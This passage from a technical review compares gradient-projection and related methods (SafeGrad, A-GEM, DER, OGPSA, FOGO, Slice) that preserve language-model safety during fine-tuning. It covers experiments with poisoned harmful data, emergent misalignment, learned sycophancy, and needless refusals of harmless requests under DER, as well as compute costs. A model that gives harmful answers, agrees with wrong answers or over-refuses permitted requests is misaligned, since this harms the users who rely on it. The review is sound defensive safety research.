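Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, apply a one-sided version of PCGrad to this problem. At each step, the method computes one gradient on the customer's data, g_user, and another on safety examples, g_align. If the two conflict, it projects g_user away from g_align to get g′_user. It then steps against

g′_user + ρ·g_align

where ρ sets the weight of the added safety term. As in EOUPCT, this term trains the model on the behaviour that the projection protects.

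The alignment loss is a KL penalty, computed on safety prompts, that compares the model with a frozen copy from before fine-tuning:

L_align(θ) = average over safety prompts x of KL(P_θ₀(·|x) ‖ P_θ(·|x))

Here P_θ₀ and P_θ are the original and current models' probabilities for the next token. This loss uses the original model's probabilities for every token, whereas training on a written refusal teaches the model one particular wording.

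Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. The defences that need safety data used 100 safety examples. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that an automated judge flagged as unsafe, and the accuracy on film reviews, averaged over five levels of harmful data.

| Method | Unsafe, 5% harmful data | Unsafe, 10% | Unsafe, 25% | Task accuracy |
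|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 16.7% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 26.8% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| PTST | 3.7% | 7.3% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the customer's data. Lisa alternates between training on the two datasets and limits how far the parameters move. PTST leaves out the safety instructions during fine-tuning and restores them when people use the model. All three got much worse as the share of harmful data rose, while SafeGrad barely changed. SafeGrad averaged 2.9% unsafe answers on Llama 3 8B and 5.8% on Qwen2.5 7B. On school mathematics, its accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

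### How much of SafeGrad's gain comes from projection?

These results can't separate the effect of projection from that of the alignment loss. When Yi and colleagues replaced the KL loss with ordinary training on refusals, using only ten safety examples, unsafe answers rose from 4.6% to 31.5%. With 20% harmful data and the usual number of safety examples, the refusal version gave 11.7% unsafe answers and the KL version 4.4%. SafeInstr, which also trains on refusals, gave 32.7%. The difference between SafeInstr and the refusal version of SafeGrad may not come from projection alone, because SafeGrad used a whole batch of safety examples at every step, while they made up only about a tenth of SafeInstr's training data.

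Yi and colleagues do not report two simple tests that would have helped: the KL loss in a weighted sum without projection, and projection with ρ = 0. The smallest ρ they tried was 0.5, which gave 4.4% unsafe answers. Raising it to 100 brought the figure no lower than 3.4% and reduced task accuracy by about one point.

Yi and colleagues measured a mild conflict. The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 on clean data, −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 with only harmful data. At a cosine of −0.05 and ρ = 1, the plain sum raises the alignment loss only if the customer's gradient is more than 20 times as long as the alignment gradient. This could happen with a KL loss, whose gradient is zero when training starts and stays short while the model is close to the original. Projection would then help, because it cancels the conflict however short the alignment gradient is. But, as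 with EOUPCT, projection has no effect until the model has begun to drift.

### A-GEM against other continual-learning methods

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the effect of projection from that of the added safety term. It treats safety training as the first task and the customer's data as the second, and compares established continual-learning methods. One of them, A-GEM, projects when gradients conflict but adds no safety term, so it resembles SafeGrad with ρ = 0. Another, Dark Experience Replay (DER), resembles SafeGrad without projection. It stores safety prompts with the scores that the original model gave each possible token, and adds the squared difference between those scores and the current model's to the loss.

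Alssum and colleagues first trained LLaMA-2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, split evenly between harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests that looked suspicious. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or programming. A-GEM and DER used 250 stored safety examples, or 500 for programming. The table shows the share of harmful requests that still got an unsafe answer, averaged over three sets of requests. In the poisoned runs, 10% of the customer's data was harmful. A dash marks a missing figure.

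| Method | Clean: maths | Clean: reviews | Clean: code | Poisoned: maths | Poisoned: reviews | Poisoned: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | – | – | – |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
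| SafeInstr | – | – | – | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Lisa | 0.0% | – | – | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Safe LoRA | – | – | – | 24.4% | 72.4% | 35.5% |

On clean data, A-GEM ranked third of six continual-learning methods on average, behind Refresh Learning and DER. The differences among these three were tiny, and A-GEM kept slightly more task performance than the other two. With poisoned data, A-GEM ranked fifth of six defences, ahead only of Safe LoRA. It still prevented most of the damage, but left 2.5 to 7 times as many unsafe answers as DER. SafeInstr, which simply mixes in safety examples, did better than A-GEM on two of the three tasks.

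Alssum and colleagues attribute A-GEM's weaker results to the direct contradiction between the safety examples and the poisoned data. As in other comparisons with replay, A-GEM also does little to recover lost behaviour, while DER keeps correcting the damage.

DER was the best overall. With 10% harmful data, it was about as safe as Lisa and did better on programming. With 30% harmful data in the mathematics task, DER gave 4.8% unsafe answers and Lisa 7.1%. On Mistral 7B with 10% harmful data, DER gave 7.1% and Lisa 19.5%. But DER made the model refuse 9% to 16% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The study does not report this rate for A-GEM, so it is unclear whether projection causes fewer needless refusals than DER.

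Learning without Forgetting, which keeps the model's internal representations of the customer's data close to those of the original model, looks as safe as DER at 10% poison. But its three figures at that level are identical to its figures for clean data, which may be a copying error. At 20% poison, its rate on mathematics was 55.6%.

Safe LoRA needs no safety data and runs once, after fine-tuning has finished. It subtracts the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained version and uses the difference to define a safety-aligned subspace. It then projects the LoRA updates of selected layers onto that subspace. This keeps only the components in directions that safety training used, whereas the methods above remove harmful components from the update.

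The results on clean data also suggest that harmless tasks conflict with safety more than SafeGrad's average cosine of 0.02 implies. A-GEM projects only when gradients conflict, so it could hardly have reduced unsafe answers from 66.0% to 0.9% if harmless mathematics problems rarely caused a conflict. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning gradients opposed safety on both harmless mathematics data and harmful data. The average cosine can be near zero even when gradients conflict in many batches. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) adds that real fine-tuning updates systematically overlap with a small set of safety-critical directions, whereas random updates in a model with so many parameters would almost never overlap much with them.

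### Later tests of SafeGrad and related methods

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, tested SafeGrad on newer models with up to 50% harmful data. They first trained each model on a safety dataset, then fine-tuned it on poisoned data with three random seeds. These are the average results for Qwen 3.5 4B with 50% harmful data.

| Method | Reviews: unsafe | Reviews: accuracy | Maths: unsafe | Maths: accuracy |
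|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SaLoRA | 54.0% | 97.5% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.3% | 95.2% | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's method | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

SafeGrad prevented about half of the damage and kept most of the new ability. However, it was now sensitive to the share of harmful data. On film reviews, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 37.7% with 5% harmful data to 44.5% with 50%. These rates are much higher than in SafeGrad's own tests, partly because the two studies used different judges. SaLoRA, which computes a safety direction once and projects it out of every later gradient, did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Safe LoRA kept the model safe here, but the model didn't learn the mathematics.

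Entesari and Fazlyab's safety training raised the rate of unsafe answers on the two larger models, from 43.4% to 54.6% on Qwen 3.5 9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% on Llama 3.1 8B. On these models, the defences were preserving behaviour that was already less safe than the original models', so the results for the smaller Qwen are more informative.

Their own method replaces SafeGrad's fixed ρ with a correction that depends on how much safety the model has already lost. It sets a limit on the share of safety examples that may get noticeably worse. Let h(θ) be a smooth measure of how far the model exceeds this limit, negative when it is within it. The update is g_user + λ∇h, with

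λ = max(0, (κh − ⟨∇h, g_user⟩) / ‖∇h‖²)

where κ is a positive constant. When h is zero, this is the same one-sided projection that A-GEM uses, with ∇h as the reference gradient. When h is positive, the method adds a push back towards safety, and when h is negative, it tolerates some conflict. On film reviews, this kept the rate of unsafe answers between 31% and 34% at every level of poison. On mathematics, the cost was large, since the model reached 26.7% accuracy and SafeGrad reached 54.2%.

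Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, give the best evidence on the value of adding projection to safety training. They fine-tuned models on four ordinary tasks, such as summarising conversations. Their method takes occasional steps that improve an automated judge's safety score. Between these steps, it shrinks the parts of the task update that would lower the score but does not remove them completely. A component with coefficient c along a safety direction becomes

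c / (1 + λw²) if c is negative, and stays c otherwise

where w measures the direction's importance and λ sets the strength of protection.

The table shows the effect of adding each part of the method in turn, averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 30B and the four tasks.

| Version | Fall in unsafe answers relative to ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Safety step | 13.4 points |
| Safety step and softened projection | 20.2 points |
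| Both, with the safety step repeated during training | 24.4 points |

The softened projection accounts for 6.8 of these points. It also restored the task performance lost in the safety step, which was 3 to 4 points in most cases. Qi and colleagues do not include projection without a safety step in this comparison, so the effect of projection alone is unclear.

They also tested four defences that only restrict the task update: Safe LoRA, SaLoRA, GuardSpace and a method that protects individual parameters. None made any model safer than it was before fine-tuning. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to classify news articles, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 24.0% to between 33.5% and 38.0% with these defences, compared with 39.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the task was mathematics, the rates with the defences were lower, between 24.5% and 28.0%. Zhang et al. (2026), in *A Guardrail for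 Safety Preservation*, had reported a rate of only 3.6% for their own method, GuardSpace, on Llama 2 7B trained on mathematics. The contrast suggests that a defence that works for one model and task may not work for another.

### Emergent misalignment

Most of these studies measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the new data, an effect that Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called emergent misalignment. They trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm when asked for everyday advice.

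Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, review several possible causes of emergent misalignment. One is catastrophic forgetting of the model's safety training, which would explain why harmless data can cause a mild version of the effect. Another is that learning to be harmful in general takes a smaller change to the parameters, and gives a more stable solution, than learning to be harmful in only one area. Fine-tuning may also strengthen an internal direction that corresponds to a malicious persona. These explanations are compatible.

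This makes projection harder to use, because a provider can collect examples of refusals but can't list every kind of behaviour that might change. The reference gradient therefore has to protect behaviour in situations that are missing from the examples used to compute it.

### Seven methods with little alignment data

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, tested whether a small set of good examples can protect behaviour more broadly. They compared seven methods:

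- mixing the alignment examples into the training data, with or without extra weight;
- a KL penalty on the alignment examples;
- keeping the model's internal representations of those examples unchanged;
- projecting the task gradient to be perpendicular to the alignment gradient, with no added safety term in their description;
- DPO on pairs of better and worse answers;
- Safe LoRA;
- O-LoRA, with alignment and the new task as successive tasks.

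In their first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, with about 300 alignment examples. They wanted the model to give bad medical advice but behave well elsewhere. This goal is artificial, but it tests whether a method can keep a change within one area. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between learning the task and staying aligned. Mixing the alignment examples into the training data made general behaviour slightly worse, and giving them enough weight to help reduced learning on the task. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods in the published comparison, and O-LoRA did so badly that they left it out. They report little variation between runs.

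The second experiment used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some training examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the proposed answer was always correct. The model became better at mathematics but also learned to agree with wrong answers that it could have corrected. This sycophancy spread to other mathematics and, less strongly, to questions about capital cities and medicine. The alignment examples showed an assistant correcting mistakes about capital cities.

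Gradient projection had the best combination of mathematical ability and resistance to sycophancy here. The KL penalty and the constraint on representations also looked promising. But the 95% confidence intervals over six training seeds were wide, even for training on the task alone, so projection's lead may be due to chance. Projection has no strength to adjust, so it appears as a single result, while other methods appear as a range of trade-offs. Safe LoRA did poorly again. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that the difference between base and safety-trained weights captures refusal but not resistance to sycophancy, which safety training may even reduce.

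### How close the alignment data has to be

Protection depended on how closely the alignment examples resembled the behaviour at risk. Only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on such problems, but corrections about capital cities did not. Azarbal and colleagues call the general pattern anecdotal, but a first-order calculation shows why one would expect it.

Suppose the task gradient is (4, −3, −2) and the gradient on the alignment examples is (0, 1, 0). Projection changes the task gradient to (4, 0, −2). The table shows the effect on two behaviours that the alignment data doesn't cover.

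| Behaviour's gradient | Cosine with the alignment gradient | Rise in its loss without projection | Rise with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 3.6η | 1.2η |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 2η | 2η |

Projection prevents two-thirds of the harm to the similar behaviour and none of the harm to the unrelated one. This may make refusals easier to protect. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that the safety gradient from a single general refusal example spans nearly the same directions as one from a whole batch. That would help explain why SafeGrad needed so few examples, and why its success may not carry over to sycophancy or emergent misalignment.

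Azarbal and colleagues also built a toy version of the problem. They trained a Gemma model to name a colour when given a point and a trigger word, with triggers from seven categories such as foods, animals, emotions and random strings. They then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions. The model learned the change but lost all its accuracy on the other categories. Mixing in training examples with one trigger from another category restored that trigger's colour but usually little else. Random strings were an exception, as examples with one string recovered much of the accuracy on the others. With five triggers from one category, the recovery often spread to other categories. Words about negative emotions recovered most slowly, which suggests that abilities close to the new task are the hardest to protect. These runs did not use projection.

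### Why the rankings differ

The kind of data explains part of the disagreement. Projection alone did well when the new data contained no examples of the bad behaviour, as in Alssum and colleagues' clean tasks and the sycophancy experiment. It fell behind when the data taught harmful answers directly. Removing one direction may not be enough then, because training can reach the same answers through other directions. *Safety Anchor* (2026) restricted harmful fine-tuning to small, randomly chosen sets of directions, and the fine-tuning still restored the harmful abilities in every trial.

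The choice of alignment loss also matters. Methods that match the original model's outputs did better than methods that train on fixed answers in three comparisons: the KL version of SafeGrad against the refusal version, DER against SafeInstr, and the KL penalty against mixed data on Qwen3-8B. A member of Azarbal's team explained in a comment that their alignment answers came from an outside dataset. Mixing these answers into the training data taught the model that dataset's patterns, and some of the preferred answers were good only in comparison with the rejected ones. The KL penalty used the same examples but kept the model close to its original behaviour on them.

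A KL penalty can also hinder learning. Kaczér and colleagues found that it prevented emergent misalignment but also blocked the narrow behaviour in the training data, and that models trained with it did badly on an arithmetic task that required behaviour very different from the original model's. They computed the penalty on the customer's data, so it opposed the change the customer wanted. Azarbal and colleagues computed it on separate alignment examples, which leaves the model freer to learn the task. The best method in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison added good, non-refusal answers to the training data, choosing those to which a deliberately misaligned model assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. They did not test gradient projection, so it is unclear how it would compare with well-chosen examples.

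## What does it cost to project at every step?

Projection is practical for protecting one or two abilities, but projecting among dozens of objectives can make training more than ten times slower. In one test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, protecting two abilities made training 61% longer. Most of the overhead comes from computing, storing and moving separate gradients, since the projection formula needs little arithmetic. Methods that reduce this overhead compute the gradients less often, make them smaller, or use them only once before training starts.

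### One backward pass per objective

A training step begins with a forward pass, which runs examples through the network and computes the loss. A backward pass then computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. One backward pass is enough for a weighted sum of any number of losses, because the sum is a single number. But that pass gives only the gradient of the sum. PCGrad needs each task's gradient separately, so it requires a backward pass for each task.

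The extra compute depends on whether the tasks share their examples. In CelebA, every photograph has labels for all 40 tasks. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute and a backward pass takes 2, training on the summed loss requires 3 units per step. Projection needs a separate backward pass for each task, which brings the total to 81 units, or 27 times as much.

Each language-model objective usually has its own examples, such as safety prompts for one and mathematics problems for another. Splitting a batch by objective therefore adds no arithmetic in principle, although several small passes use a chip less efficiently than one large pass. Most of the extra computation comes from processing the reference examples, which replay also requires. If A-GEM and replay use the same number of old examples, they do almost the same computation per step, except that A-GEM has to keep the two gradients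 separate until it has compared them.

### Memory and inner products at 7 billion parameters

At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, the gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB. The table shows how this memory adds up. Its last two rows are for a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the four 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrices in each of 32 layers. The adapter has about 8.4 million parameters.

| Stored gradients | Memory |
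|---|---|
| 1, full model | 14 GB |
| 2, full model (OGPSA's reference gradients) | 28 GB |
| 40, full model (PCGrad with 40 tasks) | 560 GB |
| 1,000, full model (OGD) | 14 TB |
| 1, LoRA adapter | 17 MB |
| 1,000, LoRA adapter | 17 GB |

Training a 7-billion-parameter model with Adam commonly uses 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB. This covers the parameters and gradient at 16 bits, plus a more precise copy of the parameters and Adam's two running averages at 32 bits each. Storing one reference gradient adds 14 GB, an eighth of that total. A thousand reference gradients would fill 175 chips with 80 GB of memory each.

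PCGrad also compares every task's working copy with every other task's gradient. For T tasks this takes T(T − 1) inner products, or 1,560 for 40 tasks. One inner product of two 7-billion-entry gradients takes only about a third as many operations as training on a single token, but the chip has to read 28 GB from memory to do it, which takes 14 milliseconds at 2 TB per second. At that speed, 1,560 inner products would add about 22 seconds to every step.

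About half of the inner products PCGrad computes are unnecessary. Each working copy of a gradient is a weighted sum of the original gradients, so its inner products can be computed from theirs. With 40 tasks, this requires 820 inner products of full gradients, 780 for the pairs and 40 for the squared lengths. PCGrad can then do all its projections on a table of these values and use the full gradients only once more, to form the final weighted sum.

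### Gradient accumulation and many chips

Large batches often don't fit in a chip's memory, so trainers use gradient accumulation. They process each batch in pieces, add each piece's gradient to a running total, and update the parameters at the end. PCGrad needs a separate running total for each task, instead of the usual single total, because it can't test for conflict until the totals are complete.

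Testing each piece separately can give a different result from testing the total. Suppose the reference gradient is (0, 1) and the two pieces of the new task's gradient are (1, −3) and (1, 3). Their total, (2, 0), doesn't conflict with the reference, so PCGrad would leave it unchanged. Projecting piece by piece would change the first piece to (1, 0) and leave the second unchanged, for a total of (2, 3). Methods that always project, such as OGPSA, avoid this problem while their protected subspace stays fixed, because removing a fixed set of directions from each piece gives the same result as removing them from the total. They therefore need only one running total.

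Training on several chips causes a similar difficulty. In the simplest arrangement, each chip has a full copy of the model, computes a gradient on its own examples, and averages it with the others. The inner product has to use the averaged gradients. With one parameter and two chips, suppose the new task's gradient is 3 on one chip and −1 on the other, and the old task's is 1 and −3. The averages are 1 and −1, which conflict, even though the product on each chip is 3, which suggests that the tasks agree. The chips therefore have to exchange every objective's gradient separately, so communication grows with the number of objectives.

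When the model is too large for one chip, each chip may hold only a slice of the parameters and of every averaged gradient. The inner product is still easy to compute, because each chip can calculate its slice's share and the chips can add up the results. Fitting the projection into the training software is harder, because the software often combines and discards gradients while the backward pass is still running. Projecting layer by layer helps, since each layer's gradient is ready before the pass ends, but it changes the method. If two layers have inner products of −2 and +2 with the reference, the total is zero, so a test on the whole model finds no conflict, but layer-by-layer projection still changes the first layer's gradient.

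Sun and colleagues mention a minor overhead for OGPSA in distributed settings, but they ran all their experiments on clusters of eight chips. The largest models are trained on far more chips.

### Measured slowdowns

The table compares training on a weighted sum with training that uses separate gradients. The first three rows come from Kurin and colleagues, the fourth from Xin and colleagues, and the last from Sun and colleagues.

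| Training run | Weighted sum or ordinary training | With separate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 40 tasks | 1 (reference) | about 35 times as long (PCGrad) |
| Cityscapes, 2 tasks | 1 (reference) | 1.3 times as long (PCGrad) |
| MT50, 50 robot tasks | about 15 hours | more than a week (PCGrad, MGDA or GradDrop) |
| Translation into 2 languages | 11.5 steps per second | 4.8 steps per second (MGDA) |
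| Safety fine-tuning, 2 references | 1 hour 49 minutes | 2 hours 56 minutes (OGPSA) |

The CelebA slowdown is somewhat larger than the factor of 27 from backward passes alone, and the inner products may account for the rest. For Cityscapes, counting backward passes the same way gives a slowdown of at most 67%. The measured slowdown is lower, probably because much of that network is used for only one task and doesn't need a second backward pass.

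A slow method is also harder to tune. Kurin and colleagues reused every method's MT10 settings on MT50 instead of tuning them for MT50. In the time one PCGrad run takes, a researcher could run the plain sum at least 11 times with different settings. This is a considerable handicap for PCGrad, because tuning explains many of the differences between published results.

Some multi-task methods save time by stopping each task's backward pass at the last shared layer and comparing gradients with respect to that layer's output rather than the parameters. One ordinary backward pass then covers the rest of the network. Kurin and colleagues found that, with this shortcut, MGDA, IMTL and GradDrop took 1.05 to 2.4 times as long to train on CelebA as the plain sum. On Cityscapes, where the shared output is large, these methods took 1.6 to 2.3 times as long and were slower than PCGrad. The shortcut works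 only if the network has a point where the shared part ends and the separate parts begin. The robot networks and ordinary language models have no such point.

In the translation experiment, Xin and colleagues also tried using the extra computation for a larger model. Their basic model had 120 million parameters. A model with four times as many layers and 187 million parameters, trained on a weighted sum of the losses, ran at 5.5 steps per second, which was still faster than the basic model with MGDA. Larger models improved the trade-off between the languages at every weighting, which none of the specialised methods did. However, a larger model also needs more computation to run after training, which this comparison leaves out, and someone fine-tuning an existing model may not have a larger one to switch to.

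The OGPSA timing is the most relevant to language models. OGPSA increased the number of input tokens by only 11%, from 3.97 to 4.39 million, but increased the training time by 61%, or 67 minutes. With 10,000 examples, three passes over the data and batches of 128, the run has about 234 steps. At the usual setting for fine-tuning, OGPSA recomputes its reference gradients only about eight times in such a run. Most of the extra time therefore probably comes from storing, moving and projecting gradients, and better code might remove much of it.

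Mixing in 10,000 general examples took longer still, at 4 hours 5 minutes, and used 25.21 million tokens. The comparison depends on the amount of general data. If the extra time is proportional to the number of examples, mixing in about 4,900 would add the same 67 minutes as OGPSA, and mixing in fewer would be faster than OGPSA.

### Refreshing the reference gradients less often

A reference gradient changes as the parameters move, but it may change slowly enough to reuse for several steps, with the projection still applied at every step. With two references, recomputing both at every step takes 2,000 extra backward passes per 1,000 steps. Recomputing them every 5 steps takes 400, and every 30 steps about 67. Small reference batches reduce the computation further.

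Sun and colleagues tested several intervals with DPO on Qwen2.5 7B. SimpleQA measures factual recall, IFEval measures instruction following, and StrongReject measures resistance to disguised harmful requests. Higher scores are better on all three.

| References recomputed | Extra backward passes per 1,000 steps | SimpleQA | IFEval | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 steps | 1,000 | 3.49 | 59.89 | 80.59 |
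| Every 5 steps | 400 | 3.35 | 63.40 | 72.64 |
| Every 10 steps | 200 | 2.91 | 61.92 | 65.04 |
| Never after the start | 2 in total | 1.50 | 60.81 | 65.07 |
| No projection | 0 | 1.57 | 63.22 | 63.60 |

Factual recall fell steadily as the references became older. With references from the start of training, it was no better than without projection. The DPO run had only about 78 steps, so the reference gradients stopped being useful quickly. IFEval scores showed no such pattern, and their differences were within the noise suggested by the study's other experiments. StrongReject scores rose when the references were updated more often. The theory doesn't predict this, because a more accurate reference protects general abilities and has no direct effect on safety.

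Supervised fine-tuning worked with longer intervals. SimpleQA scores were 3.68, 3.56 and 3.61 when the reference gradient was updated every 5, 15 and 30 steps, compared with 1.02 when it was never updated and 0.79 without projection. Updating every 30 steps instead of every 5 requires a sixth as many reference gradients and lowered the score by only 0.07. The suitable interval may therefore depend on the kind of training.

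Some methods never update their protected directions. OPLoRA takes them from the original weights, and NSPO takes them from layer inputs collected once. These methods avoid the repeated backward passes, but they can't adjust if different directions become important during training.

### Projecting inside LoRA

In the example above, LoRA shrinks the stored gradients by a factor of more than 800. At that size, a thousand gradients fit on one chip, and inner products take almost no time.

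Tekmen and colleagues worked out that, with t old tasks and p parameters, each exact GEM projection takes time proportional to t²p and memory proportional to tp. With LoRA, p is the much smaller number of adapter parameters. Their approximate version, I-GEM, runs K rounds of gradient descent, where K is between 2 and 6. It takes time proportional to Ktp, which grows linearly with the number of tasks rather than quadratically.

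I-GEM's measured speed-up of about 900 times probably came mostly from keeping everything on the GPU. GEM took 1.96 seconds per projection, but with only three tasks it never had to find more than two multipliers, which takes almost no arithmetic. Most of that time probably went on moving data to an external solver on the CPU and back. I-GEM's approximation itself would matter more with hundreds of tasks.

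The timings also leave out the backward passes. I-GEM needs a gradient for every old task, and each gradient takes a backward pass through the whole frozen model to reach the adapters. LoRA skips the derivatives of the frozen weights, which saves at most about half the arithmetic of a backward pass. A-GEM needs only one reference gradient, and its projection took 0.0002 seconds. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 10 or 11 points with all three methods, so in this test the method that needed the least compute led to no more forgetting than the others.

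With LoRA, training can change each weight matrix only by a matrix of low rank. Projection takes little compute in such a small space, but working in a small space doesn't by itself prevent forgetting, as LoRA's poor results in Sun and colleagues' experiments showed.

### Compressing past updates

*FOGO* avoids extra backward passes altogether. Its memory consists of directions in which the network has already moved, so it needs neither old examples nor their current gradients. It builds on Muon, an optimiser that evens out the singular values of each layer's update so that a few strong directions don't dominate. One step for a layer works as follows:

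1. Keep two running averages of the layer's gradient, one slow and one fast, and even out the singular values of both.
2. Compress each row from n numbers to d by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix with entries of +1 and −1, scaled by 1/√d. Combine the slow and fast versions.
3. Compare the result with a codebook, a short list of typical past directions, and subtract the parts that conflict with it. The method also slightly reduces parts that match the codebook too closely.
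4. Find the smallest full-size correction that corresponds to this change, and apply it to the slow update.

After each task, FOGO freezes the most important codebook entries and keeps later updates nearly perpendicular to them. The compression relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. By this lemma, a random projection approximately preserves the distances between a set of vectors. The required length d grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors and does not depend on n. The paper suggests values of d between 128 and 512.

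For a layer with 4,096 rows and columns and d = 512, comparing, correcting and converting back add about 4% to the computation needed to even out the two running averages. The larger increase comes from evening out two averages instead of Muon's one, which doubles that computation. The table gives total training times in minutes. The second row is for LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images, which learned ten kinds of question one after another through LoRA adapters.

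| Training run | Adam or AdamW | Muon | FOGO | FOGO compared with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training GPT-2 (125 million parameters) | 844 | 890 | 964 | +14% |
| Image questions, ten tasks | 605 | 626 | 857 | +42% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, five tasks | 5.5 | 6.6 | 10.1 | +83% |

On the image questions, FOGO's lasting memory took up just 36.7 MB. Compared with AdamW, FOGO reduced total forgetting over the ten tasks from 18.1 points to 7.1 and raised average accuracy from 60.7% to 62.5%.

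FOGO uses less storage than replay, but it isn't faster. In a test with four styles of picture, from photographs to sketches, replay with Adam stored 57.4 MB of examples and took 8.2 minutes, while FOGO stored 0.55 MB and took 9.8 minutes. Forgetting was 6.8 points with FOGO and 9.8 with replay, and accuracy was about the same. Combining the two reduced forgetting to 4.2 points.

Compression makes mild conflicts hard to detect. When two unrelated directions are compressed to d dimensions, the random error in their cosine is typically about 1/√d, or 0.04 when d is 512 and 0.09 when d is 128. The SafeGrad experiments with 25% harmful data had an average cosine of −0.05, which is about the size of this error. FOGO ignores small cosines by design, so it is better suited to strong conflicts that recur.

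The codebook is also too small for some sequences of tasks, so when old data never returns and training starts from scratch, FOGO switches to a larger, uncompressed memory. For each layer, it accumulates an n × n matrix that summarises past updates, then protects up to n/2 directions. For a square layer, that matrix has as many entries as the layer has weights, which removes the codebook's memory saving. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, this version reached 72.1% accuracy with 13.5 MB, compared with 70.7% with 12.9 MB for Gradient Projection Memory.

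Neither version of FOGO can protect what a downloaded model learned in pre-training unless its developer used FOGO during pre-training and kept the memory. The memory covers only updates made while FOGO was running, so otherwise it is empty when the first fine-tuning task starts.

### Surgery once, before training

A developer can also use conflicting gradients to choose where training starts, then train normally. Pasquali, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning*, do this with LoRA adapters. Their method, Slice, has four stages:

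1. Average the gradient of each weight matrix over a few dozen batches of new data to get G_cur, and over a few dozen batches from earlier tasks to get G_prev.
2. If the two conflict, subtract c times G_cur's component along G_prev. With c = 1 this is the usual projection, and smaller values remove only part of the conflict.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to the result and use some of its singular vectors as the starting values of A and B.
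4. Scale A and B so that their product has a variance related to that of the original weights.

The extra computation Slice needs does not depend on the length of the run. If estimating each gradient takes 30 batches, Slice needs 60 extra backward passes and one decomposition per weight matrix. That is 6% more backward passes in a run of 1,000 steps and 0.6% more in a run of 10,000. The developer still needs access to examples from earlier tasks, although Slice uses them only at the start.

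Slice loses projection's guarantee, because keeping only some singular vectors can bring back a conflict that the projection removed. Suppose the projected gradient is a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, and the old task's gradient is diagonal with entries −1 and 2. Their inner product is −2 + 2 = 0. If a rank-1 adapter keeps only the larger singular value, leaving 2 and 0 on the diagonal, the inner product becomes −2, so a step against it harms the old task. Slice's starting matrix is even further from the projected gradient, because Slice follows an earlier method, LoRA-GA, in taking B from the leading singular vectors and A from a later group. Pasquali and colleagues acknowledge that this choice rests on earlier experiments and lacks a complete theoretical explanation. Once training begins, nothing stops A and B from moving in harmful directions.

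LoRA-GA also starts from the new task's gradient but ignores the old tasks, so comparing it with Slice shows what the surgery adds. The table gives average scores over all tasks at the end of each sequence, with adapters of rank 64 and c = 1. G1 and G2 are standard sequences of text-generation tasks, and TRACE is a benchmark for continual learning. For each of the last three sequences, Pasquali and colleagues picked five of 46 tasks to make the gradients conflict as much as possible.

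| Sequence | Plain LoRA | LoRA-GA | Slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| G2 | 9.0 | 32.8 | 31.6 |
| TRACE | 10.3 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Opposite 1 | 12.5 | 17.6 | 29.5 |
| Opposite 2 | 25.1 | 16.5 | 14.2 |
| Opposite 3 | 4.3 | 14.5 | 16.6 |

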